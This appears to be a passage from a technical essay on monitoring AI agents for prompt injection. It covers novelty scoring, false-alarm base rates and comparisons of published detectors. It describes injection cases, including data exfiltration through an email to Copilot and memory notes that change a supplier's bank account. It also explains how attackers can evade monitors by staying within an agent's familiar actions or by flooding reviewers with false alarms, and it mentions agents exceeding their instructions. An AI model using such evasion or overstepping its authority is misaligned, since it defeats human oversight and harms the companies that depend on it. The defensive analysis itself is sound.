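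Copilot routinely reads emails and internal files, so the retrieval would probably not have been new. The sender might have been new if the monitor recorded senders' domains as data sources, but employees receive emails from strangers every day. Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, and the attack didn't require it to. The data leaked because the user's program displayed the answer, and that display isn't a tool call by the agent. A monitor of Copilot's tool calls would therefore have recorded an ordinary question and the usual retrievals.

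A monitor of the company's network traffic could have logged the image request, but under a Microsoft domain that the company's computers contact regularly. The attacker's server would have been a new destination only in the records of the Microsoft service, which fetches addresses for many customers and presumably contacts new servers constantly. Full addresses would probably have varied too much for a new one to be a useful warning sign.

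The best chance of detecting the injection would have been in Copilot's answer, where an image from the web could count as a first-time event if no earlier answer to this user had included one. But the operator would have to define web images as an event category in advance, and this category would raise false alarms wherever Copilot normally includes images. Reddy and Gujral recommend measures that don't depend on novelty, such as keeping outside emails separate from internal documents in the prompt and restricting where answers can load content from.

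### Which attacks the signal can reach

The signal is most likely to work when the attacker wants something that the agent doesn't normally handle. Stealing data usually requires a source and a destination, and an agent with a narrow job has few of either. The monitor could detect the attack from either the personnel query or the email to an unknown domain. AgentDojo's injection tasks range from 1 to 20 steps. Longer attacks give the monitor more chances, since one new event is enough, but a long series of familiar steps is no easier to detect than a short one.

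An alert may still come too late. If a mail-forwarding rule takes effect immediately, the call that creates it is both the first new event and the harmful one, so the monitor has to check such calls before they run. An injection that adds instructions to the agent's own memory file may cause only one first-time event, when the agent writes the file, and do its harm in a later run.

An attacker who stays within the agent's familiar behaviour causes no first-time events. The attacker doesn't need to see the agent's history, because the main actions of a common job are easy to guess. For example, anyone who sends invoices to a company can assume that its invoice agent drafts payments. If the attacker is already a registered supplier, the recipient of the payment is familiar too. A contaminated history makes the attack easier, because actions that were never part of the job then count as familiar.

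The current mix of attacks may not last either. Most of the injection tasks in AgentDojo require an extra tool because AgentDojo pairs user and attacker goals regardless of which tools each one needs. If many companies used novelty scoring, attackers would have a reason to choose goals that the agent's normal actions can achieve. For the invoice agent, that probably means changing the amount or the account number in a payment. The company could check the amount against the order and the account number against the supplier's verified bank details, whether or not the agent has used those values before.

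## How many false alarms first-time alerts produce

When an injection causes a first-time event, an analyst still has to find that event among the harmless ones. The difficulty depends mostly on how rare attacks are, as a calculation with invented figures can show.

Suppose a large company's agents complete 100,000 sessions a day, where a session is one run of a task from start to finish. One of those sessions contains a successful injection. The monitor raises an alert for every session with a first-time event, and such events occur in 70% of attacked sessions and 2% of harmless ones. On an average day, that gives about 2,000 false alarms and 0.7 real alerts, so the precision is

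$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 2{,}000} \approx 0.035\%.$$

An analyst would open about 2,900 alerts for each attack found. Catching every attack would raise the precision only to 0.05%. For half of the alerts to be real, false alarms would have to fall to 0.7 a day. That is a false-positive rate of 0.7/99,999, or about 0.0007%, nearly 3,000 times lower than the assumed 2%.

Axelsson made this argument about ordinary computers in 2000, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base rate is the share of all cases that are attacks, and the fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring that share. His example was an installation with a few tens of workstations, 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If the detector catches 70% of intrusions and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about 58% of its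 alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even if it catches every intrusion.

These figures were assumptions too, but Axelsson compared them with published test results. The results he classed as anomaly detection all had false-alarm rates at least ten times his target. Two other methods, which learned how programs normally use system calls, came close to the target, but he doubted that one set of test data could show how they would perform elsewhere. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers produce more log data while intrusions are unlikely to increase as quickly.

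### How much the attack rate matters

Reliable figures for how often injections succeed in ordinary agent sessions are hard to find, so one in 100,000 could be far off. The general formula, with $\pi$ as the share of sessions attacked, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Keeping these at 70% and 2% gives the following results.

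| Sessions attacked | False alarms per real alert | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 1 in 50 | 1.4 | 42% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 29 | 3.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 290 | 0.35% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,900 | 0.035% |

The same monitor looks excellent in the first row and nearly useless in the last. Published tests of agent detectors are much closer to the first row. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases.

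Abbasi and colleagues also calculated how their own detectors would perform if attacks were rarer. One detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of only 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks, or about 12 false alarms for every real alert. By the formula above, the ratio would be roughly 25,000 to one if one session in 100,000 were an attack. Precision also ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when the researchers changed only the share of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks. An operator therefore can't rely on a false-positive rate that someone else measured on a different mix of work.

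*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports a more extreme example from its tests of classifiers that search text for injected instructions, not for novelty. One of them, ProtectAI v2, wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the harmless tool responses in AgentDojo. A task usually involves several responses, and one flag is enough to stop it, so the classifier would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

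The chance of a first-time event also grows with the number of calls in a session. By the Good–Turing estimate, 0.6% of the invoice agent's calls open a new data source. If each session has five calls, the agent completes 44 sessions a day and about 3% of them contain a new source, so the assumed 2% is reasonable for an agent with a narrow job. At the same rate, a session of 50 calls would have a 26% chance of a first-time event if the calls were independent. New events tend to cluster, which lowers that figure, but a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls per session would probably trigger an alert in a large share of its sessions.

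### Why agents keep doing new things

First-time alerts produce false alarms partly because people ask for different things, and each new supplier, customer or project brings documents that the agent has never opened. Ordinary business software also handles new requests and documents, but it follows the same code each time, whereas an agent chooses its own steps.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) measured whether agents use the same tools, in the same order and with the same arguments, when given the same request repeatedly. Arguments matched 28% less well for ambiguous tasks than for clearly structured ones, and the wording of the task had a stronger effect than the choice of model. 60% of divergences between runs occurred in the first two steps. This is a problem for novelty scoring because an unusual first search can lead the agent to a series of unfamiliar sources.

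The choice of language model can affect the false-alarm rate even when the task is clear. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector on harmless sessions in which agents had to use stored facts, such as meeting times, to email their team. The detector checked only operations, and flagged every session in which the agent recalled something from memory and then sent an email. Stealing data through the agent's memory involves the same two operations and differs only in the recipient. Some models habitually looked up the facts before sending the email, so the false-positive rate depended on the model. This detector checked for a fixed pattern rather than a new one, but a novelty monitor that records pairs of operations would have a similar problem after a change of model.

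New tools also steadily produce first-time events. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Uber's system for monitoring agents, reports that one public marketplace listed over 16,800 MCP servers in 2025. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* cites data from Salt Labs, part of a security vendor, showing that 22% of its customers' environments had MCP-related infrastructure in August 2026, up from 16.7% in January. In Salt Labs' survey of more than 380 professionals, 77% said their agents chain actions in sequences that no single team designed in advance. Developers can't list these sequences as expected if they can't predict them.

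### How quickly the novelty wears off

First-time events become rarer as an agent's history grows, but at very different rates for operations and data sources. In the identity behind the Good–Turing estimate, an operation or data source that accounts for a share $p$ of all calls adds $p(1-p)^n$ to the chance that the next call is new after $n$ calls. This term shrinks rapidly once $n$ is several times larger than $1/p$. An agent with a narrow job has few operations and uses most of them often, so nearly all of their terms soon become negligible. An operation that accounts for one call in 500 has a 2% chance of not appearing in 2,000 calls.

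Data sources are different because many of them are rare. Once the agent has opened the folders of its weekly suppliers, it starts to come across the monthly ones, then those that send an invoice once a year. A common way to describe such growth is

$$D(n) = K n^{\beta},$$

where $D(n)$ is the number of distinct values after $n$ calls, $K$ is a constant and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. Linguists call this Heaps' law when they apply it to the number of different words in a text. The chance that the next call has a new value is the slope of the curve, $\beta D(n)/n$. For the invoice agent, $D(n)/n$ is 2% and the estimated chance of a new source is 0.6%, which gives $\beta = 0.3$. If the curve fits, the numbers develop as follows.

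| Calls so far | Chance that an operation used once in 500 calls is still unused | Data sources so far | New data sources per day at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 (one day) | 64% | 103 | 31 |
| 2,000 (nine days) | 2% | 200 | 6.6 |
| 6,600 (one month) | 0.0002% | 287 | 2.9 |
| 20,000 (three months) | Practically zero | 400 | 1.3 |
| 80,000 (one year) | Practically zero | 606 | 0.5 |

After a year, the agent still opens a new source every other day. On this curve, the false-positive rate would take nearly 40,000 years to fall to 0.0007%. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the curve keeps flattening while real companies keep finding new suppliers. If this company signs up two a week, the rate of new sources can't fall below about 0.3 a day.

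New operations come mostly from changes to the agent, such as a new tool, so alerting only on new operations would cause far fewer false alarms. About 2,300 agents like this one would together complete 100,000 sessions a day. If each used one harmless new operation a year, they would cause about six false alarms a day instead of 2,000. But these alerts would also miss more attacks, such as the personnel query. If only 20% of attacks involved a new operation, about 3% of the alerts would be for real attacks. The false alarms would also cluster, because a monitor with a separate history for each agent could raise 2,300 alerts in a few days when the company gives all its agents the same new tool.

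### What companies report

Several companies have published figures from monitoring their own or their customers' agents. They used other kinds of detectors, so the figures show how often harmless work looks suspicious, but not how many alerts novelty scoring would raise.

The most detailed review comes from Snowflake, a data-platform company. Its detector evaluates the whole sequence of an agent's objectives, decisions and actions, and looks mainly for people who misuse agents for cyberattacks. Reviewers examined 610 internal sessions that the detector had flagged.

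| Reviewers' verdict | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if all the unresolved cases were real, precision would be only 8%. Most of the harmless sessions involved work that resembles an attack, such as security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks. Snowflake found that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for knowing what the agent had been asked and authorised to do.

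Snowflake doesn't present this as the detector's accuracy in live use. The review covered only flagged sessions, so it can't show how many attacks the detector missed. The 21 confirmed cases also included attempts that other controls had blocked and agents that went beyond their instructions with no attacker involved. An analyst looking only for prompt injection might therefore count an even smaller share of the flagged sessions as real.

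In another post, Snowflake describes a two-stage version that processes about 18,000 internal sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or about 36 at most. In a trial with about 12,000 sessions from engineering staff, it flagged three people. One was flagged for a real incident, in which an agent had shut down a process for every user of a cloud workspace. The other two were doing software development that looked like network mapping. A separate trial covered about 6,000 sessions by staff who test the company's defences. The system initially found risky activity by all of them, but raised no alerts once it took their authorisation into account.

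A flag rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the 2% in the invented example, would still produce 200 alerts a day for a company with 100,000 daily sessions.

Li and colleagues describe a system at Uber that processes over 10,000 sessions a day. They say that malicious events there are extremely rare and that false alarms trigger expensive incident responses. On their benchmark of 260 harmless and 42 malicious tasks, other detectors raised up to 40 false alarms, or 15% of the harmless tasks. At that rate, Uber would get about 1,500 false alarms a day.

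Their own detector, which uses language models in two stages, caught 67% of the attacks and raised no false alarms in 260 tasks. But a detector with a false-positive rate of 1.1% would also raise no false alarms in 260 tasks about one time in twenty, and it would produce 110 false alarms a day at Uber. To show with the same confidence that its rate is below 0.0007%, a company would need about 430,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm. No benchmark of agent tasks mentioned so far is close to that size.

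The lowest alert count comes from Salesforce. In the conference talk *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026) said that the company reduces 1.8 million agent prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts without reading what customers write. According to a third-party summary of the same title, the system covers over 12,000 active agents and compares each session with the past behaviour of the user, the agent and the organisation. One of its signals is close to novelty scoring, because it responds when an agent reads data fields that it has never accessed before. The speakers found that comparing agents with their own past caused fewer false alarms than comparing users with theirs, since an agent's job is usually narrower than a person's.

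However, the summary doesn't give the share of alerts that were real or the number of attacks the detector missed. According to the summary, the team adjusts the detector to produce a chosen number of alerts. Raising the threshold can limit any detector to 30 alerts a day, so the count shows that analysts can handle the workload but doesn't show whether the alerts are accurate.

### How false alarms affect reviewers

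Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural detection, surveyed 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees for its *2026 State of Behavioral Security Report*. IT Brew reports that 43.6% found it difficult to define normal behaviour for agents, although 87% said their organisation had mostly or fully put behavioural baselines into practice. According to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, just over half typically needed at least four hours from detecting a behavioural anomaly to finishing the investigation and any repairs. That figure covers all behavioural anomalies, not only those involving agents, and Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in finding that the problem is common. The survey is therefore better evidence of how security staff see their work than of how long an agent alert takes to investigate.

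The 2,000 alerts in the invented example would occupy 1,000 people full-time if each took four hours. Most harmless alerts should take much less time, because there is nothing to repair. But even if each alert took ten minutes, the company would need about 42 analysts to find fewer than one attack a day.

Ten minutes may not be enough if the records are poor. A log entry can show that the invoice agent opened a folder but not why, so the analyst also needs the request that started the session. In Salt Labs' survey, only 12.5% of respondents could consistently trace an agent's complete path from instruction to outcome. More than six in ten expected to need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what an agent had done the day before.

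A small company gets fewer alerts, but their precision is just as low. If one session in 100,000 contains an attack, the invoice agent, with its 44 sessions a day, will encounter one about every six years. At a false-positive rate of 2%, a clerk would review about 2,000 harmless alerts in that time, or roughly one a day. That workload is manageable, but nearly every alert the clerk has seen will have been a new supplier or something similarly harmless. When the personnel query appears, the clerk may well approve it without reading it.

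Axelsson predicted this reaction. He thought a security officer would quickly learn to ignore all alarms if only a small share were real, even if the total was small enough to investigate. No one had tested this in computer security at the time, so he relied on studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. The Salesforce speakers expect about 14 days of noisy alerts for new agents while the system learns, and warn that analysts who receive these without an explanation will stop trusting the system.

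Habitual approval lowers the true-positive rate in practice. If the monitor raises an alert for 70% of attacks, but the reviewer approves nine out of ten alerts unread, the company stops at most about 7% of attacks through those alerts. Tests of detectors don't measure this loss, because they count an alert as a success whether or not anyone acts on it.

Careless approvals can also cause missed attacks. If the clerk marks the personnel query as safe out of habit, it becomes part of the agent's accepted history, and a second injection can make the agent read that database without causing an alert.

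An attacker could exploit this by causing false alarms on purpose. Axelsson repeats an old observation that guards are more careless about burglar alarms during normal working hours because they are used to false alarms then. Someone who wanted the personnel data could first send the invoice agent a few dozen emails that lead it to harmless but unfamiliar web pages. Each page would cause a first-time event and give the clerk another reason to approve the next alert, unless the monitor required further evidence before alerting the clerk.

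## How novelty detection compares with other ways of detecting intrusions

A company that can't review so many false alarms might look for a different kind of detector. Security teams have used several other kinds on computers and networks for decades, and researchers have begun to test them on AI agents.

| Approach | Input | Decision rule | Needed in advance | Can it catch an unknown attack? | Typical miss |
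|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time events | Names of operations, data sources and error types | Alert if the category is missing from the history and the score is high enough | A history of the agent's normal work | Yes, if the attack needs something new | Harmful use of familiar operations and sources |
| Signatures and injection-text classifiers | Logged events, or the text the agent reads | Alert if a fixed pattern matches or the text resembles known injections | Descriptions or examples of earlier attacks | Only if it resembles a known one | A new technique or wording |
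| Statistics on amounts and timing | Counts, sizes and intervals | Alert if a value is far from its usual average | Enough normal measurements | Yes, if the attack changes an amount | A single action of ordinary size |
| Sequence models | The order of calls | Alert if the order is new or improbable | Logs of normal sequences | Yes, if the attack changes the order | A changed argument in a normal sequence |
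| Declared allowlists | Each requested action | Refuse or report anything that isn't on the list | A list of permitted actions | Yes, if the attack goes beyond the list | Misuse of a permitted action |
| Provenance graphs | Links between programs, files and data | Alert if a link is unusual or forbidden | Complete logs, and either normal graphs or rules | Yes, if the attack creates an unusual link | An attack with the same links as normal work |
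| Supervised classifiers | Any measurable features of a run | Alert if the run looks more like the attacks than the harmless runs in training | Labelled examples of both | Sometimes | A new kind of attack, or a different agent |

If an injection makes the invoice agent query the personnel database once, a monitor that tracks the amount of activity will probably miss it, because one extra query hardly changes the day's total. An allowlist that omits that database would catch the query even on the agent's first day, when there is no history. A payment to a known supplier with a changed account number could get past nearly every method in the table, except a text classifier that recognised the injection or a monitor that checked account numbers.

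### Several detectors on the same agent runs

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these approaches on the same agent runs, which makes the results easier to compare than figures from separate papers. The agents ran on the user's own machine and kept their memory, instructions and configuration in ordinary files. Such an agent needs permission to update some of these files as part of its work. An injection can get the agent to use that same permission to save something that influences every later session, such as a note in the invoice agent's memory that a supplier has a new bank account.

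The researchers collected 55 runs in which an attack targeted the agent's files and 60 harmless runs of agents doing coding, research, system administration and general office work. Detectors that learn from normal behaviour had another 176 harmless runs for training. Each detector gave one verdict per run.

| Method | What raises an alert | Attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
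| STIDE (sequences) | An unseen sequence of six system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| AIDE (file integrity) | Any change to the agent's own files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco (rules) | A logged operation by the agent that changes one of those files | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| UNICORN (provenance) | An unusual graph of programs and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Size and timing | A file write of unusual size or at an unusual time | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
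| Decision tree (supervised) | A file write that resembles those in known attacks | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

None of the methods caught most of the attacks without also flagging a large share of the harmless runs. The last two look much better than the others, but they need a file write with a known change in size, and only 23 of the attacks had one. If the other 32 count as missed, the decision tree caught 27% of the attacks. UNICORN's totals are smaller because it couldn't process some of the graphs.

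An alert multiplies the odds of an attack by the share of attacks flagged divided by the share of harmless runs flagged. For STIDE, this factor is 1.03, so an alert is almost no evidence of an attack. The factor is 1.8 for AIDE, 2.2 for Falco and about 5.5 for the decision tree, again counting the 32 attacks as missed. If one run in 100,000 were an attack, an alert from the decision tree would raise the chance of an attack to about one in 18,000.

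AIDE compares copies of the files from before and after each run. It flagged all 32 harmless runs in which the agent had updated its own files and none of the other 28, so it detected changes rather than attacks. The number of false alarms depends on the agent's job. Across all harmless runs, including training runs, coding agents changed one of these files in 15% of runs, while system-administration agents changed an average of two per run. A file-integrity check might be tolerable for a coding agent but would be useless for a system-administration agent.

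Chen and colleagues explain the overlap formally. Let $v(x)$ be the part of an operation $x$ that a detector receives, such as the agent's account, the name of the file and the kind of change. If there is an attack $a$ and a legitimate update $b$ for which

$$v(a) = v(b),$$

the detector has to give both the same verdict. The invoice agent may add "Supplier 88 has moved to Lille" to its memory file, or "Supplier 88 has a new bank account". Both are additions to the same file by the same account. Novelty scoring has this problem too, because after the agent's first addition to the file, every later one is familiar. A detector can only separate the two notes if it receives more information, such as the text or the task the agent was doing.

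The provenance results show that more information doesn't always help detect attacks. A provenance graph records which files each program read or wrote and which program started it. The test paired each of 21 attacks with a harmless run of the same task. In every run, the logs identified the changed file and showed that the agent had written it. In 13 of the pairs, the text that could carry an injection was in a file, so the graph could also show whether the agent had read that file before writing the changed one. It had done so in 12 of the attacks and all 13 of the harmless runs. The graph's links therefore didn't distinguish the attacks, though they would help an investigator trace where a bad note came from. A graph that also marked text from outsiders, a distinction that Agent-Sentry makes, might do better.

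### How STIDE works

STIDE (sequence time-delay embedding) is the method in this test that most resembles novelty scoring. It records what happened in normal runs and raises an alert for anything it hasn't recorded. King and colleagues trace it to *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, a 1996 paper by Forrest and others on ordinary software, and credit that paper with starting decades of research on anomalies in system calls.

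During training, STIDE takes the system calls of one program in order and moves a window of six calls along the log, one call at a time. It stores every distinct sequence that appears in the window. For example, the log

*open, read, read, close, open, write, close, open*

contains three sequences. They start at the first, second and third calls, and a log of $n$ calls contains $n-5$ of them. During detection, STIDE looks up each sequence of a new run in the store. If an injected script adds a single call of a kind the program has never made, up to six windows contain that call, and all of them are new. Familiar calls in an unfamiliar order can also produce new sequences. A program may often read files and often connect to servers, but if it has never connected to a server straight after reading a file, the sequence counts as new.

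STIDE's sequences contain the types of calls but not their arguments, so a script that reads a private key can produce the same *open, read, close* as one that reads a manual. STIDE could miss the theft, while a monitor that recorded file names would log the key file as a first-time data source.

Catching all 55 attacks is weak evidence that STIDE can tell attacks from harmless runs, because it also flagged 97% of the harmless runs. At that rate, it would have flagged about 53 of the attack runs even if the attacks had left no trace. It flagged 26 of the 28 harmless runs in which the agent hadn't changed its own files. These false alarms occurred even though Chen and colleagues had already given each kind of work its own store and limited the check to a fixed set of core programs.

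The number of sequences probably explains much of this. King and colleagues recorded 15 kinds of system call and logged an average of about 3,500 events per agent run. Fifteen kinds of call can form 11.4 million sequences of six, so a training set is unlikely to include every harmless one. If only one window in 1,000 were new, and the windows were independent, a run with 3,500 windows would have a 97% chance of at least one new sequence. In reality, new sequences cluster, but a single one was enough to trigger an alert in the test. STIDE might have done better if an alert had required more than one new sequence, but the published comparison doesn't include that variant.

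STIDE's false-positive rate is a poor estimate of the rate for first-time API calls, because API calls are much coarser events than system calls. One API call can cause many system calls, most of them unrelated to the agent's goal. But a monitor that recorded long sequences of operations would have the same problem with false positives. The invoice agent's 8 operations can form 262,144 sequences of six, and its 20,000 calls can cover at most 8% of those. The agent's routine would use only a small fraction of them, but an occasional extra lookup would produce several new sequences, so it is safer to record single operations and pairs.

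### The closest test of first-time events

The size-and-timing method in the same study contains a check for first-time events. It groups file writes by file and type of operation, then calculates

$$\text{score} = \max\left(\frac{|s-\mu_s|}{\sigma_s},\ \frac{|q-\mu_q|}{\sigma_q}\right),$$

where $s$ is the change in file size, $q$ is the logarithm of the time since the last write of the same kind, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the averages and standard deviations in the harmless training runs. A score of 2 or more raises an alert, so a write has to be at least two standard deviations from the average in size or timing. If the combination of file and operation never occurred in training, the score is infinite.

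This limits how many false alarms first-time events could have caused in the test. The method flagged 7 of the 60 harmless runs, so at most 7 (12%) can have included a new combination of file and operation. The number may be lower, because unusual sizes or times could have caused some of the alerts. For the same reason, we can't tell how many of the 20 detected attacks involved a new combination. The result also covers only writes to the agent's own files, whereas a real monitor would check every data source.

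A version that pooled all four kinds of work flagged 10 harmless runs instead of 7 and caught 19 attacks instead of 20. The difference is small, but it fits the advice to give agents with different jobs separate histories.

A method based on size should have the most trouble with very small edits. The researchers' catalogue of attacks includes changes of four bytes or fewer, such as a different digit in a setting. An attacker who needs to change only one digit of a payment limit has no reason to make a large edit.

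Two features of the test limit how far its results apply to other agents. In 35 of the attacks, injected text in a message, file or tool response led the agent to make the change. In the other 20, the researchers themselves ran a file operation, such as a deletion or a change of permissions, under the agent's account. Those 20 are a fair test of what can be detected after an agent has been hijacked, but they don't show that an injection would have made a model do those things. All the runs also used the same agent program, a simplified version of the open-source agent OpenClaw.

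The 60 harmless runs come from 20 scenarios, each repeated three times, so they vary less than 60 separate tasks would. The researchers account for this in their 95% intervals, which are 20% to 48% for Falco's false-positive rate and 0% to 13% for the decision tree's. The interval for the decision tree's true-positive rate, on the attacks it could judge, is 42% to 90%. STIDE is clearly weak even with this small sample, since the interval for its false-positive rate starts at 92%, but the ranking of the better methods is much less certain.

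### Fixed rules and injection text

Falco is a program that checks system calls against rules, and its performance depends almost entirely on those rules. Chen and colleagues wrote a rule to detect changes to the agent's own files. It caught most attacks but also flagged about a third of the harmless runs. King and colleagues tested the default rules, which are meant for ordinary Linux servers, on their own collection of agent runs and got an AUROC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. Bühler and colleagues built the security part of AgentSpy on Falco with their own rules, which caught 14 of 18 attacks and raised no alerts in 32 runs without malicious behaviour. We can't rank the three sets of rules because they were tested on different attacks.

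A signature in the strict sense describes a known attack, such as a particular malicious command. The rules for AgentSpy and for the agent's own files instead describe actions that are suspicious whatever the attacker's technique, so they can catch new attacks. But someone has to decide in advance which actions are suspicious, and this was difficult for the agent's own files because the agent also had good reasons to change them.

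Injection-text classifiers check what the agent reads rather than what it does. They could detect the hidden paragraph in a supplier's email before the agent acts, even if the paragraph asks only for a changed account number. They need no history of the agent's behavior, so they can work from the first day. But they flag text that the agent would have ignored, and as the results for ProtectAI v2 showed, they can raise many false alarms on harmless tool responses.

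*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) used a simple detector as a baseline, combining a list of 26 suspicious keywords with counts, such as how often the agent used an outside address. On synthetic records of agent runs, the detector caught 57.9% of attacks and flagged 9.0% of ordinary runs. It also flagged 17.0% of the runs in which the agent had read an injection and resisted it. These last alerts are mistakes if the operator wants to detect only successful attacks, but correct if the operator also wants to detect attempts.

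An attacker can try different wordings on a publicly available classifier until one gets through. Testing an attack against the invoice agent's history is harder because the company keeps that history private, although the agent's main actions are easy to guess.

### Structure learned from normal runs

TraceAegis, the detector by Liu and colleagues, also learns the order of an agent's calls but allows for harmless changes in it. Their clinic agent first extracts the symptoms from a patient's description and then consults the relevant departments. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may consult them in either order. If the agent had always consulted orthopaedics first, a detector that stored whole sequences would treat the reverse order as new.

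TraceAegis avoids this by sorting the tools into levels. Tools that depend on earlier results go on a lower level, and tools that occur in both orders share a level. It then cuts each run into units that follow one path through the levels, such as "extract symptoms, analyse them, consult orthopaedics". The clinic's 18 departments can form 306 ordered pairs, but 18 such units can describe the agent's normal work. This makes the history much smaller, and fewer harmless combinations look new.

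A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. TraceAegis first checks whether a new run's units have occurred before and, if they have, whether the conditions hold. A run in which the agent sends the patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the check on structure but fails the check on conditions.

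Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on simulated agents for a clinic and for a car manufacturer's purchasing department. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs had unfamiliar sequences, and the other half had familiar sequences with something wrong in the content. At the clinic, TraceAegis with the language model DeepSeek-V3 caught 141 of the 150 abnormal runs with unfamiliar sequences and 148 of the 150 with familiar ones. Without the learned structure and conditions, DeepSeek-V3 caught 120 and 113, respectively.

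The result for familiar sequences matters because a check for first-time operations would miss all of them. A monitor that stored pairs of symptom and department could catch some, but it would also flag every pair it had not stored. The language model can presumably recognise that wrist pain belongs with arm pain even if no earlier patient had it.

The published precision and true-positive rates are consistent with a test of 300 normal runs per scenario. If that is the number used, TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 raised about 10 false alarms in the clinic scenario, a rate of 3%. Across scenarios and models, the implied false-alarm rate ranges from 1% to 36%, with the smallest model, Gemma-3-27B, at the high end.

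Cutting runs into units was more important than using conditions. Without the units, DeepSeek-V3's precision at the clinic fell from 97% to 65%, because the model had to summarise conditions for several departments at once and mixed them up. Removing the conditions instead lowered precision only to 90%.

In a second test, a technology company's security staff attacked an AI agent that the company uses to find software vulnerabilities. In one attack, text hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had verified the results. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such departures from the normal sequence (94%). This true-positive rate covers only attacks designed to disturb the sequence, not attacks that keep to it, and it does not measure false alarms in the company's daily work.

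The vulnerability finder always works through the same five stages, which suits TraceAegis. A coding agent that solves each task differently would produce far more unfamiliar units. TraceAegis also never removes a learned relationship between tools, so a hijacked run in the training data could make the same attack look normal for as long as the operator keeps that data.

### Classifiers trained on attacks

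A supervised classifier has an advantage over methods that learn only from normal runs because it can learn which unusual behaviour is harmless. However, it may not recognise attacks that were missing from its training examples.

King and colleagues tested whether classifiers can detect unknown attacks by removing one family of attacks at a time from the training data. XGBoost, a common method that combines many decision trees, used both the system calls and the agent's own transcript. Its AUROC was 0.988 when all families appeared in training and 0.850 on families left out of training. With only the transcript, its AUROC fell from 0.922 to 0.703. A fine-tuned language model that used only system calls did best on the missing families, at 0.922. So the classifiers could detect some unknown attacks, but less reliably than the usual test, with all families in training, suggests. Zavrak's metadata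 classifier had a similar problem with unfamiliar tasks.

Switching to a different agent program can also make a classifier less accurate. In the same study, most of the detectors tested on a different agent program still worked fairly well, but TabPFN's AUROC fell to 0.662, mainly because it had learned to use the number of temporary files. The original program created such files in every run, while the new one created none in 57% of its runs. A novelty monitor would have trouble too, since its history would lack much of what the new program did. But the operator could rebuild that history from harmless runs alone, whereas a classifier may also need new attacks.

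DriftNet, a classifier by Pinjari and Saint-Germain, has the best reported result. It receives each step's tool, arguments, response and stated reasoning, along with whether the arguments contain addresses outside the user's contacts. It labels each step as harmless, as the point where an injection entered, as hijacked, or as a resisted injection. On 1,722 synthetic agent runs, it caught 763 of 775 attacks and flagged 14 of the 947 other runs. In 98.7% of the attacks, it also identified the exact step where the injection entered, which would save an analyst a lot of work.

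There are good reasons to doubt that DriftNet would do as well on a company's real agents. One language model generated all the runs in AgentDrift, the collection used for training and testing. The invented user and organisation in a run also often happen to indicate its correct classification, so a program that looks up only those two details can classify 86% of the runs correctly. The researchers point this out and admit that DriftNet's text input may contain the same clue. The detectors from Abbasi and colleagues that failed on AgentDojo were also trained on AgentDrift.

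The bigger obstacle for the operator of a new agent is the lack of real attacks to train a classifier on. The operator could stage attacks, but the classifier would then learn only from those its own staff thought of.

### What the agent has done and what it may do

The history of what an agent has done often matches the allowlist of what it is permitted to do, but the history can include actions that aren't on the list and lack permitted actions that the agent has never taken.

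| | On the allowlist | Not on the allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| **In the history** | Neither raises an alert. The agent drafts a payment with a changed account number. | Only the allowlist raises an alert. The agent reads the board minutes, as it did in the first month. |
| **Not in the history** | Only the history raises an alert. The agent creates a mail-forwarding rule with a permission it has never used. | Both raise an alert. The agent queries the personnel database. |

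An allowlist works from the agent's first call, and an unnoticed attack can't add anything to it. It can also block an action before any harm occurs, and is less likely to stop legitimate work than blocking everything new. However, somebody has to write the list, and a developer who doesn't want the agent to fail will probably permit too much. The agent's history can then show which permissions it never uses.

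AgentSpy is an example of the declared approach. Bühler and colleagues defined four kinds of prohibited action for any agent with access to a computer: reading credentials, changing files outside the working folder, running programs from untrusted places or gaining extra privileges, and contacting unlisted servers. Each rule applies to a single system call. For example, one rule flags any attempt to open a file in the private key folder unless the file is a public key. If a task needs an exception, such as a software download site, the operator adds it to that task's allowlist without changing the rule.

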